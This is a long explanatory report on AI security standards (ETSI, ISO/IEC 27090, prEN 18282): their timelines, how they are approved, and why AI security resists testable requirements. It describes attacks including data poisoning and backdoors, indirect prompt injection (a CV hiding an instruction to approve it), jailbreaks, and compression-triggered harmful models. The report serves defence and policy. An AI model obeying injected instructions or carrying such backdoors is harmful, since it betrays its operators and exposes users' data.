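# AI security standards: why they came late, and how shared frameworks give practitioners common ground

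## What is an AI security standard, and what is a reference framework?

AI security is the part of cybersecurity that protects AI systems, their models and their data against deliberate attack. An AI security standard is a document on how to provide that protection, adopted by a recognised standards body through a set procedure of consensus and voting. Such standards are recent. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European Standard, appeared in December 2025. The global counterpart, ISO/IEC 27090, appeared in October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue.

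Organisations had been running AI systems for years by then, and their security teams worked from reference frameworks. A reference framework is a published, shared structure of terms, threats or controls. A control is any technical or organisational measure that reduces a security risk. A non-profit, company or government agency can publish a framework without an international vote, and teams adopt it if they find it useful.

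### What counts as security

An AI failure is a security failure when an attacker causes it. If a car's vision system misreads a stop sign in fog, that is a safety failure, but if it misreads the sign because somebody altered it to fool the system, that is a security failure, though the crash may be the same. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, therefore leaves out design flaws that cause errors without an adversary. AI ethics deals with other questions, such as whether a system treats people fairly and whether anyone can explain its decisions.

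Using AI for defence, such as to spot intruders on a network, is also a separate subject, because the AI is the tool rather than the thing being protected. ISO/IEC 27090 leaves it out, as IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a specialist firm's summary of the standard, notes. The standard also leaves out criminals' use of AI to attack other people.

Security overlaps somewhat with safety. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which is a safety measure. Some users try to trick a model past its refusals (a "jailbreak"). Vassilev and colleagues class this as an attack, so a security document may well cover it.

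### The main attacks

Ordinary security controls keep attackers away from files, accounts and servers. They do much less against an attacker who uses the model's normal inputs and outputs, as most of the attacks below do at least in part.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. One form plants a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a particular pattern, such as a square of white pixels in a picture, and behave normally otherwise. Access controls protect a company's own dataset, but not text and pictures it collected from the open web. ETSI concedes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where public training data came from, so that they can check whether they used data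 later reported as poisoned.

Evasion happens once the model is in use. The attacker changes an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, and the model misclassifies it. Firewalls and password checks don't catch this because the input arrives through a channel that is open to everyone.

Attackers can steal a model in two ways. An intruder can copy the file that holds the model's parameters, and the familiar defences protect that file as well as they protect any other valuable file. A customer with a legitimate account can also send many queries and work out details of the model from the answers, which is called model extraction. Limiting the rate of queries, one of ETSI's examples of a control, slows extraction but doesn't rule it out.

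Attackers can also extract training data through a model's answers. With the right prompts, a generative model may reproduce pieces of that data, including personal or confidential material. A related attack, membership inference, determines only whether a given record was in the training set, but if the set came from a clinic, that can reveal that someone was a patient there. Vassilev and colleagues warn that even cryptographic methods that keep data secret during training can leave the trained model open to such attacks.

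Prompt injection exploits the way developers build applications on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The application combines the developer's instructions with text from other sources and sends both to the model as one prompt. In direct prompt injection, the user types text that makes the model follow the user's instructions over the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the system leaves instructions in something the model will later read. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, in which a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

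David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece because security professionals kept mistaking prompt injection for an older problem, SQL injection, which is an attack on databases. In both attacks, the attacker gets data executed as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is command and which part is data. A language model has no such division, because it receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. Filters for suspicious phrases fail too, since an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

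Ordinary security measures can still limit the damage. For example, a model that reads email from strangers should have only the permissions its owner would give a stranger.

Drafters disagree about how much of this ordinary security belongs in an AI security document. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. prEN 18282, the draft European standard meant to support the cybersecurity rules in the European Union's AI Act, explicitly excludes conventional cybersecurity, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the draft. ETSI covers both, with access control and vulnerability disclosure alongside data poisoning. ISO/IEC 27090 has a clause on applying general information security and an annex on AI versions of conventional attacks, according to IsecT. A team that picks one of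 the narrower documents still needs an ordinary security programme as well, though this is hard to tell from the titles.

### Who writes the documents

- ISO and IEC are the global standards organisations. They write information technology standards jointly, hence the prefix ISO/IEC.
- CEN and CENELEC are European standards bodies, and their joint committee JTC 21 drafts AI standards.
- ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is the third standards body that the EU recognises.
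- NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, publishes AI guidance for voluntary use.
- OWASP is a non-profit community of software security practitioners that publishes free guides and risk lists.
- MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.
- CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry group that publishes guidance on securing AI.
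- The Cloud Security Alliance is an industry association that publishes controls for cloud services and for AI.

### Requirements and guidance

The first thing to check in any of these documents is whether it states requirements, which somebody can fail to meet. Standards drafters use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Under ETSI's standard, developers shall release cryptographic hashes, a sort of digital fingerprint, for the model components they share, so that recipients can check that the components are authentic. Developers and operators should use independent security testers. A developer can therefore conform to the standard without using independent testers, but not without releasing the hashes. Certification, in which an outside body checks an organisation or product and issues a certificate, needs "shall" statements.

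The table runs from the least formal kind of document to the most formal.

| Kind | Who issues it | Requirements or guidance? | Certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | Government agencies, companies, non-profits | Guidance | No |
| Risk list | Mostly communities, such as OWASP with its ten leading risks for language model applications | Guidance; names and ranks risks | No |
| Threat catalogue | Research bodies and agencies, such as MITRE (ATLAS) and NIST (its attack taxonomy) | Describes attacks and possible countermeasures | No |
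| Control catalogue | NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, ISO/IEC | Measures to choose from; they bind where a law, contract or scheme makes them binding | Only through such a scheme |
| Technical specification | ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC, ETSI | May state requirements | Possible if it does and a scheme exists |
| International standard | ISO/IEC | Either | Only if it states requirements |
| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the European Commission's request | Requirements that correspond to a law | A separate matter; conformity brings a legal presumption |

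A document's formal rank does not determine how strict it is. ISO/IEC 27090 is a full International Standard, but it offers information and guidance, so nobody can obtain a meaningful certificate against it. ETSI's text sets requirements, even though an earlier edition was a technical specification, which is a lower rank. In ISO's own system, technical specifications are for work that is still under development or lacks the agreement needed for a full standard, and technical reports, which only inform, rank lower still. ETSI has also issued a companion document on how to assess systems against its requirements, but that document is not a certification scheme.

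Formal standards can also refer to informal documents. ETSI's standard cites OWASP's AI Exchange, a free online guide, under ten of its thirteen principles.

Harmonised standards get their force from European law. The European Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements to cover, and the bodies draft and adopt a standard. If the Commission then publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard carries a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission, this means authorities presume that a system which complies with the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirements. An annex to each standard will match its clauses to the articles of the AI Act, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, grants the presumption only to the extent that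 the standard covers those requirements.

The label "EN", for European Standard, means that Europe's national standards bodies must adopt the text as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The label does not oblige companies to follow the standard or create a presumption of conformity, which requires citation in the Official Journal. ETSI's document is an EN, but that status alone does not give developers a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, even if they follow the document in full.

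### Two governance documents that pass for security standards

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST AI Risk Management Framework is a set of AI security requirements, though both often come up when people ask about AI security standards.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that organisations can be certified against, but these requirements concern management. They call for what ISO (2023) describes as an AI management system, meaning policies, objectives and processes for the responsible development and use of AI, which the organisation repeatedly plans, carries out, checks and improves. ISO says the standard takes this approach "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Ashley Casovan writes in a column for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, that ISO/IEC 42001 sets objectives for an organisation, while other standards set targets for the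 AI system itself. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a working procedure for managing AI risks, but not that anyone has tested its chatbot against prompt injection or that the chatbot withstood the test.

ISO/IEC 42001 is easy to mistake for a security standard. Customers who want proof that a supplier's AI is secure will look for a certificate, and this is the best-known one with AI in its title. It also resembles ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for managing information security, and ISO sells the two together at a discount as an "AI and information security management package". However, ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the ISO/IEC subcommittee for artificial intelligence, while ISO/IEC 27090 comes from the one for security.

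The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and sets no requirements. It groups its advice under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and treats security as one of several properties of trustworthy AI, along with safety, privacy and fairness. It is linked to security work partly because NIST also writes some of the most widely used cybersecurity guidance, and partly because Vassilev and colleagues take their concepts of security, resilience and robustness from it.

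In *Filling AI's Cybersecurity Best Practice Gap*, Cozzupoli and Salomon (2024) list NIST's framework among the updates to existing cybersecurity risk frameworks and control catalogues. A few paragraphs later, they write that the lack of a comprehensive risk management framework for threats specific to AI, including adversarial attacks, needs immediate attention, even though NIST's framework had been out for a year. An organisation that follows the framework will have people responsible for deciding which attacks matter and what to do about them, but they will have to find the attacks and the controls in other documents.

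## How long have the formal standards taken, and where did the time go?

ISO/IEC 27090 took four years and one month from the opening of the project to publication. prEN 18282, the European draft for the AI Act, dates from October 2024 and still isn't a standard. ETSI turned its technical specification into a European Standard in eight months. In the two slower cases, voting took only a few months, and most of the time went into writing drafts and dealing with comments on them.

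### ISO/IEC 27090

An ISO/IEC standard goes through a fixed series of stages. National standards bodies vote on whether to open the project, and a working group of experts writes a text. The national bodies on the committee then comment on a committee draft. Next, national bodies have twelve weeks to vote on a Draft International Standard, which passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Finally, national bodies accept or reject a final draft in an eight-week vote.

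ISO/IEC opened the ISO/IEC 27090 project on 15 September 2022. Comments on the committee draft closed eighteen months later, on 21 March 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024). Another thirteen months passed before the first full vote. BSI's *Draft ISO/IEC 27090* (2025), the British standards body's copy of the draft, came out on 16 April 2025, and the vote closed on 10 July (ISO/IEC, 2025). The final draft was ready eight months later, and ISO/IEC registered it on 12 March 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). Publication took another seven months, with ISS giving the date as 14 October 2026 and IsecT's summary, *ISO/IEC 27090*, also giving October.

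The project was 31 months old when countries first voted on a complete draft, and the two votes together took about five of the 49 months. The public entries don't show how the committee used the remaining time, though it probably spent some of it waiting between meetings.

The comments changed the document. ISO lets a committee publish straight after a successful draft vote if it makes no technical changes, but this committee went through the final draft stage. The title changed too. In 2022 it included "security threats and failures", which would have covered accidents as well as attacks. By April 2025 the committee had dropped "failures", and it later added "compromises". The words "Guidance for" were still in the title in March 2026 but were gone from the final draft that ISO/IEC (2026) issued in June.

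### prEN 18282

The European draft is narrower, covering high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Act applies its strictest rules short of a ban to these systems. The finished standard will carry the presumption of conformity if the Commission accepts it.

The national members of CEN and CENELEC normally vote twice on a draft standard. The first vote comes at the public enquiry, when anyone in a member country can also send comments through the national standards body. The committee then revises the text and submits it to the members for a formal vote. Approval depends on both how many members vote in favour and how large a population they represent.

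In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act, to be delivered by the end of April 2025. Work on the cybersecurity standard formally began only on 2 October 2024, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026). About sixteen months of the delay therefore came before the project formally existed, leaving seven months for a job that had taken the ISO committee years.

CEN-CENELEC planned to send the draft to enquiry by 27 August 2025 and did so on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. Part of the overrun came from a check that ordinary standards don't face. Before the enquiry, the Commission examines each standard it has requested to see whether the text could carry a legal presumption. In late 2025 it found that the cybersecurity draft needed a series of improvements, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness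 Newsletter* (2025). The drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite, planning to finish a new version before Christmas and settle comments on it by the end of January 2026. The enquiry opened three months after that deadline.

The Commission's check accounts for only part of the delay, since the draft had already missed its August date when the rewrite began. The check may also have saved time later, because a standard that passed every vote but failed the Commission's assessment would be of little use for the AI Act, and the committee would have to reopen it.

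DIN (2026) took comments from the German public from 15 May to 15 July 2026. Neither the European nor the German entry for the project gives a result for the vote, and the German one still lists the May draft as the latest text. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed prEN 18282 as under development. At the time of the enquiry, CEN-CENELEC forecast publication on 12 January 2027. That would be 27 months after the project started, compared with 49 months for ISO/IEC 27090.

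### What happens to the comments

People who comment on a draft standard usually ask for a specific change to a specific clause, and somebody has to answer each comment. In JTC 21, the European AI committee, the project editor proposes the answers and circulates a revised text. Experts who disagree can ask for reconsideration, and the group discusses those requests in meetings.

JTC 21's draft on risk management drew more than 400 requests for reconsideration, ETUC reported. The committee's draft on quality management, prEN 18286, drew 1,288 comments at the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), and the committee set aside a five-day meeting in London for the requests that followed. In November 2025 it adopted a new calendar with strict time limits for settling comments, which suggests that its members also saw that stage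 as a bottleneck.

More routine standards spend months at this stage too. ISO/IEC 27000, an overview of the information security standards family, was recently revised. Its public enquiry in Slovenia, where the national body was adopting it as a European text, ended on 2 October 2025. The formal vote opened more than six months later, on 15 April 2026, and was due to finish within seven weeks (ISO/IEC, 2025). The finished document has 11 pages (IsecT, *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published*, 2026).

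### Skipping the formal vote

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. First, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would make final comments before the enquiry. Second, if a draft passed its enquiry, the committee could skip the formal vote and publish it, leaving any comments from the enquiry for the next version.

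The last provision, postponing the comments, probably saves the most time. If ISO/IEC 27000 is any guide, dropping the formal vote saves about two months, and postponing the comments saves another six. Postponement is also the more serious concession, because it gives up the chance to correct the text between the two votes. A second vote on an unchanged text wouldn't add much, since the members have just approved it.

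If a national body pointed out during the enquiry that a test for data poisoning would pass a system that is easy to poison, the committee would normally have to deal with that comment before publication. Under the exceptional route, the flawed test could go into the published standard, and companies could build their procedures around it until a new version arrived. CEN-CENELEC says JTC 21 will start preparing the next version immediately after publication, but that version must also go through a procedure. The Commission could still decline to cite the flawed standard in the Official Journal.

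The arrangement also gives some national bodies a reason to vote no at the enquiry. A body that broadly liked a draft but had one serious objection could once vote yes and expect an answer before the formal vote. Now a yes may send the draft to publication with the fault still in it. If this leads to more no votes, the shortcut could save less time than its designers hoped.

The first AI Act standard to reach enquiry after the decision, prEN 18286, failed on both measures, the number of members in favour and the population they represented. There's no evidence that the new arrangement caused this, and the 1,288 comments suggest that members had many other reasons. The shortcut applies only after a successful enquiry, so the committee had to work through the comments. By July 2026 Portail Qualité listed EN 18286 as a published standard, less than six months after the enquiry closed and well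 ahead of the January 2027 date in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). So a committee under pressure can handle a very large number of comments quickly, which weakens the case for leaving them to a later edition.

Whether prEN 18282 takes the shortcut depends on its own enquiry. Its forecast publication date already falls just outside the target of late 2026.

### ETSI's shorter route

ETSI started from a voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity, which the UK government published in January 2025 after a global consultation in 2024 and brought to ETSI. ETSI completed the resulting technical specification, TS 104 223, on 15 April 2025, about two weeks early. The European Standard, EN 304 223, followed in December.

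ETSI was fast partly because of its procedure. A technical specification needs approval only from the ETSI committee responsible for it, so ETSI could publish one before national standards bodies held their enquiry and vote on the European Standard. By then, developers had been able to read and use the specification for months. ISO/IEC 27090 had no such intermediate edition, so people who wanted its advice early had to buy a draft.

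The eight or eleven months also leave out earlier work by other people. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association, traces the standard to the UK code and to 2023 guidelines on secure AI development from the cybersecurity agencies of the UK and the US. Counting from those guidelines, the standard took about two years, which is still quick but closer to the time prEN 18282 has taken.

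ETSI also set itself an easier task. Its specification has 15 pages, compared with 46 for the draft of ISO/IEC 27090 that went to ballot in April 2025 and more than 50 for prEN 18282. It states general principles with requirements under each, while prEN 18282 has to match its clauses to the wording of the AI Act and supply criteria for deciding whether a measure is good enough. ETSI's result therefore doesn't show that JTC 21 could have finished in eleven months if it had tried harder.

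### Slow compared with what?

The table compares the main dates with the growth in AI use. The third column counts calendar months from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The fourth gives the share of EU businesses with at least ten employees that used AI, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

| Date | Standards work | Months after ChatGPT's release | EU businesses using AI |
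|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | ISO/IEC 27090 project opens | 2 months before | – |
| 2023 | ISO/IEC 27090 in drafting | 2 to 13 | 8% |
| October 2024 | prEN 18282 project opens | 23 | 13.5% (2024) |
| April 2025 | ETSI completes TS 104 223; ISO/IEC 27090 goes to ballot | 29 | 20% (2025) |
| December 2025 | ETSI releases EN 304 223 | 37 | 20% (2025) |
| May 2026 | prEN 18282 goes to enquiry | 42 | – |
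| October 2026 | ISO/IEC 27090 published | 47 | – |
| January 2027 | Forecast publication of prEN 18282 | 50 | – |

The standards are clearly late relative to AI use. The first of these documents to set requirements arrived almost two and a half years after ChatGPT, and the global standard took almost four. The share of EU businesses using AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2025, so companies weren't waiting for a standard. That share counts any use of AI, including trivial uses, so it doesn't measure how many businesses had a system worth attacking.

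The ISO committee started work before ChatGPT came out, though, so it wasn't late for chatbots. It then had to write about a technology that kept changing. The published text covers prompt injection, so the experts took in at least some of the developments since they started. IsecT's *AI security standard 27090* is scathing about ISO's "sausage machine" but concedes that standardising anything in such a fluid field is extremely difficult.

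For other kinds of AI, the count should start before ChatGPT, because banks and hospitals were using machine learning well before 2022. ETSI's reference list includes 2020 guidance on auditing AI from the UK's data protection regulator and a 2021 playbook on trustworthy AI from the US health department. Counting from 2020, ISO/IEC 27090 came six years late, and the count could fairly start even earlier.

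The timelines for the AI documents look fairly ordinary compared with those for other standards. IsecT says an ISO standard takes "about 3+ years", so ISO/IEC 27090 was slow, but not unusually so. The schedule for prEN 18282 allows eight months from enquiry to publication, which is short for a European standard. The same stage is due to take fourteen months for a draft vocabulary for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products and software, even though that document mostly defines terms. It went to enquiry in October 2025, with publication planned for December 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 40000-1-1* (2025).

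Cloud customers waited longer for a security standard. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006, and ISO/IEC 27017, the international standard on security controls for cloud services, appeared in 2015. That nine-year gap is about twice the one between ChatGPT and ISO/IEC 27090. The comparison makes AI standards look somewhat faster than they were, because it counts from the start of the cloud business but from a late point in the history of machine learning. Counting AI from 2020 or earlier would narrow the difference.

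Connected devices are a cleaner comparison because ETSI used the same route for them. The UK published a code of practice for consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers in October 2018. ETSI turned it into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Going from code to European Standard took twenty months for devices and eleven for AI, where ETSI's earlier experience presumably helped.

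Standards bodies do not appear to have been unusually slow with AI, except on prEN 18282, which has missed its own deadlines by a wide margin. CEN-CENELEC's own *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* uses the phrase "long-overdue standards" in describing the Commission's appeal to the committee in November 2025. The larger problem is that businesses adopted AI much faster than any of these procedures can run. Even a committee that finished in an ordinary three years would have left them without an international standard until late 2025.

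### The EU's postponement

The missing standards eventually delayed the law. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. JTC 21 was already warning in April 2025 that "delays should however be anticipated" (ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

On 19 November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, the Commission proposed amending the Act so that the start of the high-risk duties would depend on the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards. The amended law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software. For AI in products that already have their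 own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it delayed them by one year, to 2 August 2028.

The standards are voluntary, so companies could legally have complied with the Act without them. But each company would have had to work out for itself what the Act's cybersecurity article requires of its product, with no assurance that an authority would agree. This is much harder for small companies than for large ones, which can pay lawyers and engineers to do it, and a small company may have to start again when the standard comes out.

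The cybersecurity standard was only one of those missing. In July 2026, Portail Qualité also listed the drafts on risk management, datasets, bias, logging, transparency and human oversight as still under development, so finishing prEN 18282 on time would not have kept the August 2026 date in place. The Commission had other motives too, since it presented the Omnibus as a way to cut administrative and compliance costs for businesses. The missing standards gave it a concrete reason to delay these duties, but it is hard to say how much of the postponement would have happened anyway.

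Under the old timetable, providers of high-risk systems would have had to meet the cybersecurity rules about two weeks after the German public enquiry on prEN 18282 closed. If CEN-CENELEC publishes the standard on 12 January 2027, providers will have just under eleven months before the first of the new deadlines. The Commission must also cite the standard in the Official Journal, and any time that takes will leave providers with less.

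## Why is AI security hard to turn into testable requirements?

The committees spent most of their time on drafting, probably in part because AI security is hard to write as testable requirements. A requirement works if two competent assessors reach the same verdict on the same system. To write such a requirement, drafters need a defined property, a repeatable test, and at least one known measure that lets a system pass.

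ETSI's rule that developers release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share meets all of these conditions. The property to be tested is that the downloaded file matches the one the developer released. The recipient computes the file's hash and compares it with the published one, and gets the same answer every time. Any developer can produce hashes with free software.

Standards bodies expect drafters to write requirements that can be tested. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025) advises people who write documents for assessors to use, and it covers both requirements and their test methods. ETSI's *Assessment criteria*, a note for drafters, is stricter in that every requirement must have a means of verification with a verdict of pass or fail.

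"The system shall resist prompt injection" is not a testable requirement because it doesn't specify which injected instructions count, how many the assessor should try, or whether a chatbot that ignores 99 out of 100 passes. Definitions can have a similar problem. prEN 18282 defines an adversarial example, the altered input in an evasion attack, as one with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. That is fine for a glossary, but an assessor has to know how small the perturbation must be and how different the behaviour. Counting changed pixels isn't enough to decide what is small, since an altered road sign can differ a lot from a clean one and still look to a driver like an ordinary dirty sign.

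### SQL injection and prompt injection

David C's comparison of the two attacks is useful because drafters can write a good requirement for SQL injection. The property is that text from a visitor never runs as a database command. The measure is the parameterised query, which works whatever the visitor types. An assessor can therefore check the code to see that every query with outside input uses parameters, without having to invent attacks. The result also covers wordings that no attacker has thought of yet.

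Assessors have nothing equivalent to inspect for prompt injection, because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream. Developers can mark outside text as data, train the model to give their own instructions priority, or run a detector over incoming text. David C objects that all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. These measures can make attacks less likely to succeed, but an assessor who finds them in place learns only that the developer tried to prevent attacks. David C warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

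Research on web security developed around systems that were easier to test. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier surveys of the field generally assume deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries. Testers rely on both, because deterministic processing gives the same output for the same input, and a trust boundary gives the developer a definite place to put a check. The paper lists hostile instructions in natural language among the unresolved problems.

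MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses lists prompt injection as CWE-1427 and SQL injection as CWE-89, so people drafting standards can refer to either one precisely. They can also name a measure that removes SQL injection, but they can't yet do that for prompt injection.

David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Developers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he thinks they can't fix it in a language model. If the risk is still too high after they have limited what the model can do, they may need to build the product without a language model.

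### Defences without proofs

The difficulty extends well beyond prompt injection. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, and developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

Vassilev and colleagues cite two discouraging theoretical results. The first is that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a classifier that withstands them, so requiring a detector doesn't avoid the problem. The second is that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training can make the behaviour rarer without removing it. However, the second result doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find the prompt, which matters because an attack that takes a year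 of work is a much smaller problem than one that takes an afternoon.

A bigger worry for drafters is that published defences have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. Vassilev and colleagues write that new defences often appear very powerful but quickly prove weak against attacks their designers hadn't foreseen. They think researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it, but doing this properly is slow and difficult, so many evaluations are less rigorous than they should be. A defence's score in the paper that introduced it is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform several years later, when attackers can learn from a standard which defence to expect.

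Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,000 papers on machine learning attacks and defences between 2021 and July 2024. But the papers' results are often impossible to compare because they use different assumptions and methods, and the field lacks reliable benchmarks.

Making a model more robust against attack can lower its accuracy and make its results less fair. To set a pass mark, drafters would also have to decide how much of that loss to accept, and research can't decide that for them. A minimum level of robustness for hospital software might cause it to miss more disease in ordinary patients, in return for protection against attacks that may never happen. For a system that controls entry to a secure building, the same trade-off might be worthwhile. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk to accept, because the acceptable level depends so heavily on how the system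 is used.

Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system has a given property, would solve part of this problem. It is very expensive, so engineers in avionics and cryptography use it mostly where regulations demand it. Nobody can yet apply it to the largest models at acceptable cost, so a standard can't sensibly require it for a chatbot.

### What 300 clean tests prove

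Without a proof that a system is secure, an assessor has to attack it and count how many attacks succeed. For example, a standard might require a chatbot to withstand 300 test attacks, and the chatbot might withstand them all.

If 300 attacks on a system all fail, the success rate isn't necessarily zero. If the attacks are independent and each has the same probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, that chance is just under 5%, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 1%. When every attack fails, dividing three by the number of attacks approximates this bound. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 tests aren't enough to show that.

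Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. One success may be enough to get the data the attacker wants.

More testing helps, but the numbers grow quickly. The table gives the worst case that each result leaves open.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
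|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the worst case below 5% over 100 attempts, a laboratory would need more than 5,800 clean tests.

A pass mark of no successful attacks in 300 attempts would also give inconsistent results. A system with a true attack success rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. Two laboratories testing it separately would disagree about 38% of the time, even if neither made a mistake.

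Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, make a similar complaint about the attack success rate, the standard measure in this field. It is the share of test inputs that get the system to give an unacceptable response. They warn that the rate describes a single test session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it. Averaging over repeated sessions gives a rough value, but the rate also depends on the choice of inputs. A banking chatbot needs test inputs about banking, for example, so comparing its rate with that of an unrelated application can be misleading.

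Real attackers break two assumptions behind this arithmetic: that the test attacks are a fair sample of the attacks the system will face, and that the attempts are independent.

Attackers look for whatever works best against the particular system, so an assessor may learn very little about that attack from an average over the tests. Publishing a fixed set of test attacks in a standard would make this worse, because developers would tune their systems to pass those tests and attackers would try something else.

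Attackers also learn from their failures, so the hundredth attempt is likely to be better than the first. Once an attack works, they can reuse it, perhaps against other products built on the same model. The laboratory's own tests may not be independent of one another either. If its 300 attacks are small variations on one idea, they provide much less evidence than 300 independent attacks would.

Dependence can also favour the defender. An attacker who repeats a failed attempt a hundred times may fail a hundred times. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so an operator who watches for failed calls to the system's tools may spot an attack early. The 63% is therefore an illustration of how little a clean test result can rule out, even under simplifying assumptions, rather than a forecast for a real chatbot.

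Vassilev and colleagues still think testing before release is worthwhile. It can close off many routes of attack and make an attack require more resources than most attackers are willing to spend. But they suggest that organisations which trust models with high-stakes work may need other measures too.

### Systems that change and evidence that is missing

Even a sound test result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. Suppliers update their models, and customers adapt them with their own data. Ordinary software changes too, but reviewers can compare the old code with the new and focus on the differences. Vassilev and colleagues note that organisations may not be able to audit a model's parameters as they often can open-source code. After an update, an assessor may have little basis for deciding which earlier test results still hold.

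A security assessment of a model may no longer hold after a change that looks purely technical. Developers often compress a model to run on a phone by storing its parameters as less precise numbers. This is called quantisation, and it tends to make a model easier to attack. Researchers have also found that someone can prepare a model that appears harmless at full precision and becomes harmful after compression, so an assessor who tests only the original could miss the harmful behaviour.

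The result also depends on the system around the model. An injected instruction would embarrass a company that uses a model to answer questions about opening hours, but it could expose private data at a company that gives the same model access to customer records. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the model can do whatever its tools allow, which is a particular problem for AI agents. A supplier therefore can't pass one verdict on its model to every customer. Somebody has to assess each application, which costs far more.

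Assessors may also be unable to see the training data, which they would need to check directly for data poisoning. Few developers of foundation models, the large general models that other companies build on, publish key details of their data sources. Some developers don't even control the data. A large dataset may be a list of links to files on other people's servers, and the server owners can change those files.

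Testing the finished model is a weak way to check for poisoned training data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning can survive later safety training, and theorists have described undetectable backdoors, although nobody has yet proved them practical. A drafter who can't write a test for "contains no backdoor" can instead require records of where the data came from, as ETSI did. An assessor can check those records, though even complete records don't prove that the data is clean.

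Finally, drafters have had little incident data to work from. People who write fire codes can study burned buildings to learn which doors and sprinklers made a difference. For AI systems, much of the evidence has come from researchers' demonstrations, which show that an attack is possible but not how often it happens or which measures reduce losses. Victims have little reason to publicise an attack, and some won't know about it, since an injected instruction can look like ordinary text in a document. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. Without such records, operators may be unable to work out what happened, leaving drafters with no new evidence for the next standard.

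### The "objective criteria" in prEN 18282

The scope of prEN 18282 commits its European drafters to a demanding target, "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal against a given vulnerability. BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems* records that this target was already in the proposal to open the project, so it was set before the committee had found that it could meet it.

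The AI Act requires cybersecurity solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Engineers can easily disagree about what is appropriate, so someone has to define criteria that an assessor can check.

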